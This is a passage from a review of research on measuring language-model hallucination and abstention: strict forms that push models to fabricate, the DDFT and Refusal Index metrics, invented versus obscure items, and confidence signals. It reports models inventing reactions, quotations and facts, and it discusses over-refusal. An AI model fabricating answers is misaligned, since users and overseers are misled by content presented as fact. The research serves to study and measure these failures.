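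A comparison of two Qwen models of the same size is more informative. Qwen3 4B fabricated answers to 57% of the questions about missing items, and a later 4B release did so for 25%. The difference can't be due to size and most likely comes from training.

### The same question in prose and in a form

Many programs that use language models ask the model to fill in a form with fixed fields instead of writing prose, so that other software can read the result. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested whether this affects fabrication by asking the same unanswerable question in three formats.

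In one set of items, a model saw a social media post with the number of likes and replies (12,400 and 870, for example) but not the text of the replies. It had to describe how people had reacted. In the first format, it answered in a few sentences. In the second, it filled in a form in which every field could be left empty or marked "insufficient evidence". In the third, it filled in a form that required a sentiment chosen from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quotation, with no way to say that the evidence was missing.

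The table gives the share of replies in which the model invented a reaction. Most values come from 40 replies, so even a measured 100% is compatible with a true rate as low as 91%.

| | Prose | Form with a way out | Form without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

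Given the same evidence each time, GPT-5.5 abstained in almost every prose reply and in every reply on a form that allowed abstaining, but it fabricated an answer in all 40 replies when the form did not allow it. A developer who tested only the first two formats would not have seen the fabrication.

The ranking of the models changes too. Haiku fabricated in more than half of its prose replies but never in the strict form, because it refused to fill in the form and wrote an explanation instead. Opus did the same in 39 of 53 attempts. Such replies are honest, but software that expects a completed form would treat them as failures. The strict form makes a model either invent something or break the format, so it measures which of these the model prioritizes, not whether the model can tell that the evidence is missing.

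Giving the models a way to decline to answer worked for GPT-5.5 and mostly for Opus, but it did little for the open models. In a further test, Usman used software that forced five of the open models to produce a valid form, with "insufficient evidence" among the permitted choices. None of the five chose it for the overall sentiment. Two chose it for how controversial the post was, after they had invented the sentiment, the themes and a quotation.

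Explicitly telling models not to infer sentiment didn't reliably prevent fabrication either. The instruction cut fabrication in prose from 39% to 4% in an earlier version of the task, but with the strict form it made no difference for four of the six models tried, including GPT-5.5, though with only ten replies per model.

Usman counts any claim about what people thought of the post as a fabrication. That seems too strict for the social media items, since 12,400 likes are some evidence that people approved. The label is harder to dispute for a second set of items, support tickets whose details include the customer's priority level and number of earlier contacts but not what the customer said. On these, GPT-5.5 fabricated in none of the 20 prose replies and in all 20 strict forms. In the forms, it always invented the customer's mood, which it had to choose from a list, but never the quotation,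 because it could write "no quote available" in a text field.

None of the three Claude models fabricated anything about the tickets in any format, even though Sonnet had fabricated in at least 90% of its replies about the posts. When the tickets included what the customer had said, all three Claude models and GPT-5.5 filled in every field correctly, so they weren't declining out of general caution. The results come from one independent researcher using artificial examples, and the effects could differ in size on real forms. But a change from 0% to 100% with the same question and evidence is too large to be due to chance.

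### An attempt at a composite index

The tests so far each report a rate of fabrication. Baxi (2025), in *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)*, instead put a trap about an invented person into a longer conversation and combined several measures into one index. The conversation is about a textbook concept such as natural selection, and another language model asks the questions in five turns:

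1. Explain the main idea.
2. Give a specific real example.
3. Give a detail of that example that someone could check, such as a date or a name.
4. Comment on the views of an expert, who is invented.
5. If the model accepted the expert as real, answer a further question about them.

The model starts with a reference text on the concept. Baxi repeated the conversation at five levels, from the full text to none. Nine models discussed eight concepts at each level, so each model was given the trap 40 times. Three language models scored every reply from 0 to 1 for accuracy and, separately, for coherence, which here includes relevance to the question.

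The index has no weights. It is a ratio:

index = (H × R) / (A + 1 − C)

H is the largest share of the text that Baxi could remove while the model's average accuracy stayed at 0.7 or higher. R is the model's average coherence over the five levels. A is the average accuracy of its incoherent replies, those scoring below 0.5 for coherence. C is the average coherence of replies that scored above 0.2 for accuracy.

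Because A is in the denominator, a model scores lower when its incoherent replies are more accurate. GPT-5 has an H of 1, an R of 0.690, an A of 0.982 and a C of 0.690. Its index is therefore 0.690 / (0.982 + 0.310) = 0.53, which puts it seventh of nine. If its incoherent replies had been half as accurate and nothing else had changed, its index would have been 0.86, which would have put it third. Baxi's reason for the penalty is that accurate facts in a garbled reply may not reach the reader. This might justify giving no credit for those facts, but it doesn't justify deducting points.

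The published correlations point to the same problem. Accuracy on the trap has a rank correlation of −0.82 with the index, so models that handled the trap more accurately tended to get a lower index. Baxi interprets this as evidence of the opposite, that models that reject the invented expert score higher. Accuracy on each of the other four turns also correlates negatively with the index, though none of these correlations is statistically significant.

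The labels don't match the stated cut-offs either. Baxi defines an index of 0.30 or below as "brittle" but gives this label to four models that scored between 0.47 and 0.55, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. By the cut-offs, those four are "competent" and no model in the study is "brittle".

Even with a better formula, nine models would be too few to support the study's broader claims. Baxi infers that robustness is unrelated to model size from a correlation of 0.08, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.58 to 0.68, which includes fairly strong relationships in either direction. The 40 traps per model are also not independent, because they repeat eight concepts at five levels. Baxi describes the test as a diagnostic tool rather than a leaderboard, and the trap could be useful for that if its results were reported separately, because mentioning a nonexistent expert in passing tests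 a model differently from asking whether the expert exists.

### Whether an invention stands in for an unknown fact

People ask about obscure real things far more often than about randomly invented ones, so tests with invented items matter mainly if models treat the two alike. Jung and Gonen argue that they do. They compared invented items with real terms and names that appear at most 15 times in their text collection, using eight models, two sets of items and four kinds of question. Across these 64 combinations, abstention rates on invented items correlated at 0.76 with those on rare items and at 0.32 with those on common items.

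This correlation supports using inventions to compare models, but it doesn't show that models abstain equally often on inventions and rare items. Suppose one model abstains on 90% of inventions and 50% of rare items, and another on 60% and 20%. Testing with inventions would rank the two correctly and give the right difference between them, but it would overstate by 40 points how often each abstains on rare real items. Part of the correlation could also come from general caution, because a model with a high criterion for answering will abstain more on any unfamiliar item.

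Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, found that for both artworks and research papers, models were more likely to abstain on questions about invented items and had more trouble with obscure real ones. Their benchmark mainly consists of long conversations in which models must cite sources, but this finding comes from a smaller experiment with short questions, which used the same templates for invented and real items. The real artworks had been shown in local galleries by little-known artists, and the real papers had fewer than 50 citations.

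Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title is absent from the training text, whereas an obscure real one appears rarely. Those few appearances may be enough to make the title seem familiar but not enough to supply the answer. A guess about a real painting also has some chance of being right, so the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe applies only to real paintings. The experiment had only 50 questions in each group, which gives a single model's rate a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. The results are therefore stronger evidence that a gap exists than of its size for any one model.

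The two studies are compatible, since one looks at how models compare with each other and the other at how often they abstain. Together they suggest caution in interpreting a low fabrication rate on questions about things that don't exist. A model that declines to describe a nonexistent paper may still make up the findings of a real one that it barely encountered in training. A high rate is more informative, because a model that readily describes things it has never encountered is unlikely to abstain when a name is faintly familiar.

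*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that a model's confidence in its answer tracks whether the answer is correct, but not whether the question can be answered at all. If that holds generally, making a model abstain when its confidence is low would help with obscure facts but could miss questions about made-up things, so a developer would have to test for each separately. The finding leaves open whether a model has some other internal sign that a question is unanswerable.

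### The effect of reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on twenty datasets with questions that are unanswerable or leave out necessary information. Jung and Gonen report its finding that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, although one might expect reasoning to help them notice that a question has no answer.

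Jung and Gonen's own results seem consistent with this. When asked whether invented terms existed, OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, set to reason briefly, wrongly said yes for 4% of them, but when asked what the terms meant, it explained 55%. For a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 9% and 67%. Most of the models without reasoning training explained fewer of the invented terms, but they also differ from the reasoning models in other ways, so isolating the effect of the training requires testing the same model before and after it.

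GPT-OSS fabricated less often when it reasoned more, but Jung and Gonen could score only the replies it finished before running out of space. At the medium setting, it explained only 41% of the invented terms, but left about a fifth of its replies to that question unfinished. For questions about place, its fabrication rate fell from 73% to 44%, but it finished only a quarter of its replies. The rate could have fallen only because the model didn't finish the replies in which it would have fabricated.

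Fan and colleagues compared models from the same family with and without reasoning. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning turned on, especially on obscure real items, while the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend. The result from AbstentionBench therefore doesn't hold for every model. Fan and colleagues suspect that effective reasoning makes a model better at detecting the limits of its knowledge, so the effect may depend on how well the developer trained the model to reason, not just on whether it reasons.

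## Experiments that make a model answer what it refused

A question about an invented battle has no correct answer, so a tester doesn't need to estimate whether the model could have answered it. Most questions people ask do have answers, and when a model declines one, the tester has to make it try to find out whether it could have answered. Pan and colleagues built the Refusal Index on this idea. It measures sensitivity, which is how closely a model's abstentions match what it doesn't know, and is meant to give the same result however often the model abstains.

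### Two passes and a table

In the first pass, the model may answer or refuse. Pan and colleagues then ask it the refused questions again and instruct it to always answer. If it still refuses, they count the reply as wrong. Every question then has two labels: whether the model refused it in the first pass, and whether the model is wrong when it has to answer.

A hypothetical model refuses 500 of 1,000 questions. If it had to answer them all, it would get 500 wrong, including 375 of the ones it refused.

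| | Right when it answers | Wrong when it answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Answered in the first pass** | 375 | 125 |
| **Refused in the first pass** | 125 | 375 |

This gives a number for every cell in the four-cell table of useful answers, fabrications, over-refusals and proper abstentions. A leaderboard would show the first two separately but combine over-refusals and proper abstentions into one total.

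The index condenses the table into one number. Pan and colleagues define it as the correlation between two rankings of the questions, one by how likely the model is to refuse them and the other by how likely it is to get them wrong. The index is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if the model tends to refuse the questions it would get right.

The two passes give only a yes or no for each of these likelihoods. To get from the table to the rankings, Pan and colleagues assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for refusal and one for error, and that each score follows a bell curve. The model refuses a question if the question's refusal score is above one cut-off, and gets it wrong if the error score is above another. The total numbers of refused and wrong questions determine the cut-offs. In the example, half the questions are refused and half are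 wrong, so each cut-off is in the middle of its curve. The only remaining unknown is r, the correlation between the scores, which is set to the value that reproduces the 375 questions that are both refused and wrong.

With both cut-offs in the middle, the share of questions above both is

1/4 + arcsin(r) / (2π)

Setting this equal to 0.375 gives arcsin(r) = π/4, so r is 0.71. A standard formula turns this into a correlation between ranks:

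index = (6/π) × arcsin(r/2)

The result is about 0.69. If only 250 questions had been both refused and wrong, the overlap would equal what chance produces, and both r and the index would be 0. No formula this simple exists for other totals, so a computer searches for the r that fits best.

The index is useful because it should not change when only the model's caution changes. The next table shows the same invented model with its refusal cut-off lowered and raised, while r stays at 0.71.

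| | Refuses 200 | Refuses 500 | Refuses 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 480 | 375 | 180 |
| Wrong answers | 320 | 125 | 20 |
| Refused, but would have been right | 20 | 125 | 320 |
| Precision of answers | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| F-score | 53 | 50 | 30 |
| Hallucination rate | 62% | 20% | 2% |
| Net score | +16 | +25 | +16 |
| Refusal Index | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The hallucination rate falls from 62% to 2% although the model's judgement about what it knows never changes. Here, d′ from signal detection theory is almost as steady as the index, at 1.39, 1.35 and 1.39. Both measures use the same four counts, with slightly different assumptions about the curves, so a tester who has run both passes can calculate either.

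### Results for 16 models

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025 (counting one model's reasoning mode separately) on SimpleQA and four other datasets. The table gives some of their SimpleQA results. The intervals show the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

| | Refused | Accuracy | Refusal Index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 9% | 0.52 | 0.45–0.60 |
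| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 93% | 2% | 0.52 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 74% | 5% | 0.49 | 0.45–0.53 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79% | 6% | 0.30 | 0.22–0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 19% | 0.30 | 0.23–0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 34% | 0.28 | 0.19–0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41% | 8% | 0.12 | 0.03–0.20 |

GPT-4.1 refused 6% of the questions and GLM-4.5 refused 79%, yet their indexes are nearly the same. Claude Sonnet 4 refused about as often as GLM-4.5 but was much better at choosing which questions to refuse, and 58% of its answers were right, compared with 31% of GLM-4.5's. Leaderboard counts would show this difference in precision, but not whether it came from better judgement or more knowledge.

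A model can have a high index without being useful. Claude 3.5 Haiku shares the top score, but it answered only 7% of the questions and got 2% right. The index describes how well a model orders questions when it decides what to refuse, so readers also need the model's accuracy and refusal rate.

Pan and colleagues find that accuracy accounts for only about 24% of the variation in the index. The link appears even weaker on SimpleQA, where accuracy and the index have a correlation of about −0.1 across the 16 models. The link is weak partly because abstaining lowers accuracy, whatever the model knows.

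They also report no strong correlation with the refusal rate, but the correlation is about 0.5 on the same SimpleQA results. With 16 models, the true value could be anywhere from near 0 to 0.8. If the correlation is real, it might mean that developers who train models to abstain also teach them when to abstain. It could also mean that the index hasn't fully removed the effect of caution.

Pan and colleagues conclude that a model's family predicts its index best. Both Claude models scored 0.52, and the two GPT-4.1 models scored 0.28 and 0.27. All the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models scored lower than their accuracy would predict. This suggests that something in each developer's training matters more than size. But the evidence is limited to two to four models per family and which side of a regression line they fall on, and some models in the same family differ a lot. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored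 0.30 and Flash-Lite 0.12, and GLM-4.5 scored twice as high as GLM-4.5-Air. Qwen3-32B, the only model tested both with and without reasoning, scored 0.34 each way.

The index also depends on the questions. The five models tested on facts from Wikipedia all scored higher there than on SimpleQA, averaging 0.48 instead of 0.37. The average fell to 0.32 when Pan and colleagues mixed in questions whose accompanying documents lacked the answer, and to 0.24 when they mixed in questions whose documents contradicted each other. Any answer to those added questions counts as wrong, so a low index means the models didn't refuse them much more readily than questions they could answer from memory. Pan and colleagues suggest that models need a partial trace of an answer to judge whether they know it. That would fit the finding that confidence tracks whether an answer is correct better than whether a question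 has an answer.

### How steady the index is

Pan and colleagues wrote four prompts for the first pass to test whether the index stays the same when the model's caution changes. The mildest is an instruction to answer only if confident. The strictest is an instruction to prefer abstaining over risking a wrong answer, along with ten example questions, six of which end in abstention.

The paper reports results for five models as a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation across the four prompts divided by the mean. On average, this was 0.39 for the refusal rate, 0.31 for accuracy, 0.22 for the F-score, 0.19 for precision and 0.09 for the Refusal Index. The paper's claim that the index varies about 70% less than other measures is accurate as an average across the other four, but the index varies about half as much as precision alone.

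Another number in the paper makes the index look steadier than it is. Between the prompts with the fewest and the most refusals, the index changed by an average of 7% of its mean, but rises and falls partly cancel out in that average. The changes for the five models were +6%, −19%, −7%, +14% and +42%, which average 18% when the signs are ignored. That is still only about a third as much as the change in the F-score, which fell for every model, by 54% on average, or in precision, which rose for every model, by 49% on average.

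The 42% is for Google's Gemma-3-12B, which got 5% of SimpleQA right and refused 16%. Very few of its refusals can therefore have been mistakes, so the index is based on few questions. Its published score is 0.25, which falls outside its published 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.19. At least one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different run, so Gemma's place in the ranking means little.

Pan and colleagues also checked the index against a method that takes far more computation. They asked each SimpleQA question 100 times and measured how well the share of replies that were not refusals separated questions the model got right from questions it got wrong. Across models, the results had a correlation of 0.85 with the Refusal Index, higher than with any other measure they tried. This is good evidence that two passes can replace a hundred. However, both methods rely on the same model's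 refusals, so their agreement can't show that either would predict how the model behaves with real users.

The evidence on rankings is less favourable. Pan and colleagues ranked models by each measure in eight settings (the four SimpleQA prompts and four other tests) and calculated how well the eight rankings agreed. With 1 as perfect agreement, agreement was 0.87 for accuracy, 0.90 for the F-score, 0.69 for precision and only 0.47 for the Refusal Index.

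The paper argues that the other measures agree so well because accuracy and refusal rates are themselves stable, and that the agreement that matters is what remains after controlling for both. Controlling for accuracy alone lowered the F-score's agreement to 0.10, but precision stayed at 0.63, ahead of the index at 0.50. The index came first only when both were controlled for, with 0.49 against 0.39 for the F-score and 0.37 for precision. This supports the claim that the index contains something the other measures don't. It also means that anyone who ranks models by the index on one test should expect a fairly different order on the next.

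The index needs more data as well. To reach the same relative precision as the F-score, a tester needs about 25% more questions.

### Bell curves and chance

The hidden scores are an assumption. Pan and colleagues compared four mathematical forms for the link between them and found that the bell-curve version fitted best on average. This is weak evidence for the bell curves. Once the totals of refused and wrong questions are fixed, only one number in the table can still vary, and some value of r will always reproduce it exactly, so the bell curves would fit just as well if they were the wrong shape. The four prompts provide a better test, because a wrong shape would tend to make the index drift as refusals increase. The index drifted little for most of the five models.

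The calculation also makes a less obvious assumption, that the model behaves the same way each time. It treats a refusal as certain above the cut-off and impossible below it. But language models can choose words partly at random, and Pan and colleagues ran theirs with this randomness switched on.

Suppose a test has 500 hard and 500 easy questions. The model has a 75% chance of refusing each hard question and a 75% chance of getting it wrong if it answers. For each easy question, both chances are 25%. Ranking the questions by the chance of refusal gives the same order as ranking them by the chance of error, so the model's index is 1 by definition. But over the two passes, about 281 hard questions and 31 easy ones will be both refused and wrong, or 312 in all, and the calculation gives an index of 0.37 instead of 1.

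So a measured index well below 1 can mean either that a model puts questions in the wrong order or that it orders them correctly but acts on that order inconsistently. Pan and colleagues describe the scores they found as far from perfect refusal, which is true of what users would experience, since they also get only one reply. But a developer would want to know which problem a model has, because asking it several times and refusing when most replies refuse would improve its choices only if the order is right.

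### Whether a forced answer shows what a model knows

A forced answer can overstate what a model knows when a guess happens to be right. It can also understate it when the model fails to recall a fact it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates these recall failures from facts that the model never stored. It reports that the leading models had stored nearly all the facts, but failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when they answered directly. Letting them think first cut this by more than half, to 11% or 12%.

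If a tester demands an immediate answer in the second pass, the model will get some questions wrong that it could have answered with a little thought, and it will get credit for having refused them. Pan and colleagues reduce this problem by telling the model to reason through each question before answering. But an ordinary model may reason less thoroughly than one trained to do so, so the second pass may understate some models' knowledge more than others'.

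The forced pass could also lower the quality of answers because its instructions differ. To rule this out, Pan and colleagues looked at questions that a model answered under two different prompts. The two answers were both right or both wrong more than 90% of the time. This agreement is weaker evidence for models that are rarely right. Only 6% of Gemma-3-12B's answers on SimpleQA were correct, and at that accuracy two unrelated sets of answers would match on 89% of questions, almost always because both were wrong.

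### Asking more than once

A tester can ask each question many times and measure how often the model answers correctly, instead of relying on a single forced answer. In a 2024 paper on what models learn from new facts, Zorik Gekhman and other researchers used these rates to sort facts into four grades. A fact was "highly known" if the model's most probable answer was right with every set of worked examples placed before the question, and "maybe known" if it was right with only some of them. It was "weakly known" if the right answer appeared only when the model picked its words with some randomness, and "unknown" if the right answer never appeared.

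Testers who want a plain yes or no have to choose a cutoff on this scale, and strict and lax cutoffs lead to different errors. If a model gets a question right 95% of the time, a rule that requires ten correct answers out of ten will count the question as unknown in about 40% of tests. If a model gets a question right only 5% of the time, a rule that requires at least one correct answer in fifty will count it as known in 92% of tests, even though a user who asked it would get a wrong answer 95% of the time.

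In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested whether these borderline cases are rare among easy questions. They used 544 short tasks that most people can do, grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions. In one task, which Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* uses as its example, the model is shown a neon sign and has to give the colour of the third letter of each word.

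The five best of the 18 models succeeded on 96% to 98% of single attempts. When one success in four tries was enough, they solved every task family (four versions of the same task). When they had to succeed consistently, on repeated runs and on all versions of a task, they averaged 85.8%. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader, with 92.4%. The article describes the remaining 7.6% as one easy question in thirteen, but that is the share of families, so the model fails on a much smaller share of single questions.

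The least consistent model scored about 99% under the lenient rule but 19% under the strict one, so an estimate of what it can do depends heavily on the rule.

These numbers don't apply directly to factual memory, because most of the tasks test perception, counting or reasoning, and 73% of the wrong answers came from visual tasks. When a model fails one version of a task, that version may be harder for it, which is a different problem from failing the same question on a second try. Kelly and colleagues also deliberately collected tasks on which models are unreliable, starting each family from a prompt that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries. The results still show that one correct answer doesn't guarantee another, even on questions a child could handle.

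Repetition can mislead in the other direction, because a model may give the same wrong answer every time. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on graduate economics problems, giving each problem five times. When the models answered without an explanation, they got 55% right, and their stability score was 0.86, meaning they changed their answer an average of 0.7 times over the five rounds. Adding a red herring to the problems lowered accuracy to 44% but left stability almost unchanged at 0.87.

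A tester therefore has to compare repeated answers with the correct one rather than rely on whether they agree with each other. A model that abstained only when its answers varied would not have detected the red herring's effect at all.

### Wrong answers from models that have the facts

So far, a question has counted as unknown if the model gets it wrong when it has to answer. But models sometimes get a question wrong even though they can state every fact it requires.

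Simhi and colleagues at Google and Technion, who separated ignorance from error, named their method WACK, for "wrong answer despite having correct knowledge". The Stack's *Are hallucinating GenAI models careless or just plain ignorant?* reports that models with the same knowledge make different errors. Two models may both know a fact, but a change of prompt may cause only one of them to get it wrong. A tester therefore needs a separate list for each model of the questions it can answer correctly but gets wrong.

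In that work, the researchers provoked errors by changing the text around a question. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found errors without doing this. They paired scientists with very similar careers and wrote a description that fits both, then added one fact that rules one of them out. In their simplest example, the model has to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, and only the statement that this person did not come up with special relativity separates the two. The model sees only the names and the description, so it has to recall that Einstein came up with the theory.

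For each of the 2,925 questions, Hu and colleagues also asked the model about the deciding fact separately for each scientist. The table shows results for four models with little or no reasoning, and for one of those models with more reasoning.

| | Wrong choices | Both separate facts right | Wrong choices when both were right | Share of all wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.5% | 97% | 2.0% | 78% |
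| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 86% | 7.9% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 76% | 19.0% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, more reasoning | 6.2% | 86% | 2.6% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 60% | 34.5% | 55% |

At the lower setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both separate questions correctly but still chose the wrong scientist in 424 cases, 61% of its errors. DeepSeek V3.2 chose the wrong scientist in over a third of the cases where it answered both separate questions correctly. Random guessing between two options would be wrong half the time, so knowing the facts helped DeepSeek V3.2 less than one would expect.

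When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The models can evidently compare two descriptions, but they have trouble recalling the right fact while choosing between two names. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot and GPT-5.2 slightly, while Gemini did slightly worse with it. Gemini had helped to write the questions, so its low error rates may not be comparable with the other models'.

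Hu and colleagues propose that a model follows whichever association appeared more often in its training text, even when the question rules it out. They can't observe this directly because the training texts are not public. Their results contradict a simple version of the idea, that models pick the more famous name, because every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. They conclude that the misleading associations must be more specific, such as between a person and a particular award or university, but they haven't measured those.

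Models made similar errors on questions about everyday choices, where the question contains all the information needed. One question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. On 500 questions of this general kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

Asking again may not expose such errors. Hu and colleagues tested several methods that look for uncertainty in the output of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, for example by checking whether its repeated answers agree. These methods scored between 0.53 and 0.58 at telling wrong choices of scientist from right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Larger models may give clearer signs of doubt, but without such signs a model has little basis for abstaining when it is wrong in this way.

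The 424 cases do not fit naturally in a table with only known and unknown questions. If "known" refers to the facts, they are known questions that the model answered wrongly, and the four-cell table has no cell for those. If "known" refers to the question, as in Pan and colleagues' second pass, they are unknown questions, and the wrong answers count as fabrications, like an invented birthday. The second rule suits a measure of conduct, because a user who asks which scientist fits the description gets the wrong name whether or not the model knows the facts, and an abstention would have been better. But it hides the cause of these errors, and so how to fix them. Teaching the model more facts would not help, whereas having it look up or write out both profiles before choosing probably would.

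The rule also makes "known" a property of one wording under one set of conditions. The same fact can count as known when a tester asks for it alone and as unknown when the model has to use it to choose between two names. A model may also be right three times in ten under either condition, and whether it should then answer depends on the penalty for a mistake. A tester who has recorded the 30% can judge an abstention under any penalty. If the tester has recorded only "known" or "unknown" from a single forced answer, the same abstention will count as over-refusal if that answer happened to be right and as good judgement if it was wrong.

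## Confidence, hedging and internal activity as signs of knowing

Counting abstentions misses any difference in how a model treats the questions it answers. Suppose a model answers all 1,000 questions on a test. On the 400 it knows, it puts nearly all the probability on one answer. On the rest, it spreads the probability over several candidates and picks one. This difference in probabilities is a sign that the model can tell the two kinds of question apart, but a count of abstentions would miss it because the model never abstains. The difference might also appear in how sure the model says it is when asked, in its use of phrases such as "I think", or only in its internal activity.

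The practice of asking models whether they know goes back to 2022, when Saurav Kadavath and other researchers, most of them at Anthropic, had models estimate the chance that an answer they had just proposed was true. They also trained models to predict, before trying a question, whether they could answer it. Later studies mostly summarize such estimates by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

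### What a model's probabilities reveal

A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it writes, and the average logarithm of these probabilities over an answer is a simple confidence score. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) tested how well this score indicates whether the answer is right. Four open models with seven to nine billion parameters answered 5,000 questions from the TriviaQA dataset and 3,000 from Natural Questions.

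Psychologists use the term metacognitive efficiency for how well people's confidence tracks their performance, given how good that performance is. Their usual formula needs a choice between two alternatives, which open questions don't offer, so Cacioli uses a measure from information theory:

efficiency = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is right when all we know is the model's accuracy. I is how much of that uncertainty disappears once we also know the confidence score. For a model that is right 60% of the time, H is 0.97 bits. Suppose the more confident half of its answers is 80% right and the other half is 40% right. The average uncertainty within the halves is 0.85 bits, so knowing the score removes 0.12 bits, or 13% of the total.

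| | Accuracy, TriviaQA | Efficiency, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Efficiency, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base model) | 48% | 30.0% | 0.85 | 14.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58% | 26.3% | 0.83 | 15.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56% | 20.6% | 0.79 | 8.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 63% | 15.1% | 0.76 | 10.8% |

All four models' probabilities help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but the models' ranking depends on the question set. Cacioli describes Gemma-2 as the least informative on both sets, although Mistral has the lowest value on Natural Questions. Efficiency and accuracy have a rank correlation of −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0 on Natural Questions. With four models, a correlation of at least 0.80 in either direction would occur by chance a third of the time.

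Earlier versions of the paper reported a perfect inverse ranking, in which the least accurate model had the most informative confidence. Cacioli withdrew that claim in July 2026 after finding that the automatic grader often missed right answers inside longer sentences. It missed 53% of one model's right answers but 26% of another's. With better grading, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 points and its efficiency fell from first place to third. Cacioli's earlier *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) used the same kind of grader and found Mistral better than Llama-3-8B-Instruct at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the order reverses on the corrected grades.

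A difference in verbosity between two models can therefore look like a difference in self-knowledge. The corrected grader still makes such mistakes. In a check of seven models, 18% of the answers it rejected were correct, and this rate was 2.4 times as high for the most affected model as for the least affected.

The scores could still be useful to a developer. If a system keeps only the half of the answers with the highest probability, accuracy rises from 48% to 74% for the Llama-3 base model, from 58% to 83% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 63% to 80% for Gemma-2. Cacioli reports that these gains rank the four models in the same order as efficiency does. Some agreement is expected, because both measures compare the same scores with the same grades. A model with accuracy near 50% also has more room to improve. The base model achieved 55% of the largest gain its accuracy allowed, Llama-3-8B-Instruct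 59% and Gemma-2 47%, which reverses the order of the two Llama models.

One efficiency figure per model also hides large differences between subjects. Science and technology was the weakest subject for every model. Gemma-2's probabilities removed 28% of the uncertainty about its answers on popular culture but only 8% on science and technology.

### Stated confidence and invented subjects

Most users never see these probabilities, but anyone can ask a model how confident it is. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked four small open models and found that stated confidence was highest when the models were fabricating. The AUROC ranged from 0.28 to 0.36 across the models, which means a right answer got a higher rating than a fabrication only about a third of the time.

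This result and Cacioli's AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.85 come from different signals and different kinds of questions, so they may not conflict. Cacioli used probabilities and compared right with wrong answers to real trivia questions. Mason and Anand used the models' own ratings. They compared right answers to questions such as the capital of France with fabricated answers about things that don't exist, such as a syndrome with a made-up name. Confidence was highest on the inventions that sounded plausible.

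The choice of questions could explain part of the conflict. If confidence doesn't track whether a question has an answer, as *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* reports, the AUROC would fall towards 0.5, but not to 0.28. Some of the high ratings may also have belonged to good replies, since a model that says there is no such syndrome, and is sure of it, should give a high rating. If the analysis grouped ratings by type of question rather than by reply, such denials would have helped produce the inversion. Mason and Anand don't report how they handled these denials, the number of questions or the rating scale for this result.

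The choice of signal probably matters more than the choice of questions. In a separate experiment, Mason and Anand gave the same four model families 100 questions with known answers and 100 unanswerable ones, which were mostly about invented people, events and papers. They measured the entropy of each reply, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on one next word and high when it spreads the probability over many. Entropy separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 0.76. The probabilities therefore gave a useful signal on invented subjects, where the models' own ratings had pointed the wrong way.

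That comparison is imperfect because the first experiment scored whether the reply was right, and the second scored whether the question was answerable. The paper is also inconsistent about whether plausible fabrications have higher or lower entropy than known facts. They have higher entropy in one figure, but lower entropy according to the caption of another. A proper test would collect ratings and probabilities from the same models on both obscure real questions and invented ones.

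Mason and Anand argue that the failure is unavoidable when a supervisor sees only text. Their first proof concerns a question about a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto. An honest model should answer if the study exists and abstain if it doesn't. A fixed rule whose only input is the question will do the same thing in both cases, so it must fail in one of them. The proof holds for a fixed rule, but a real model's parameters come from its training text, which would differ between the two cases. The second proof shows that if checking a claim takes more work than a supervisor can do, the supervisor will reward true and false versions alike, so training can't teach the model to tell them apart. This is a plausible reason for fabrication to persist.

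Neither proof predicts that confidence should be higher for fabrications. If it were reliably higher, the supervisor could reverse the ratings and get an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.72 from text alone. Users are at risk because the direction of the difference may change with the type of question, and they usually don't know which type they have asked.

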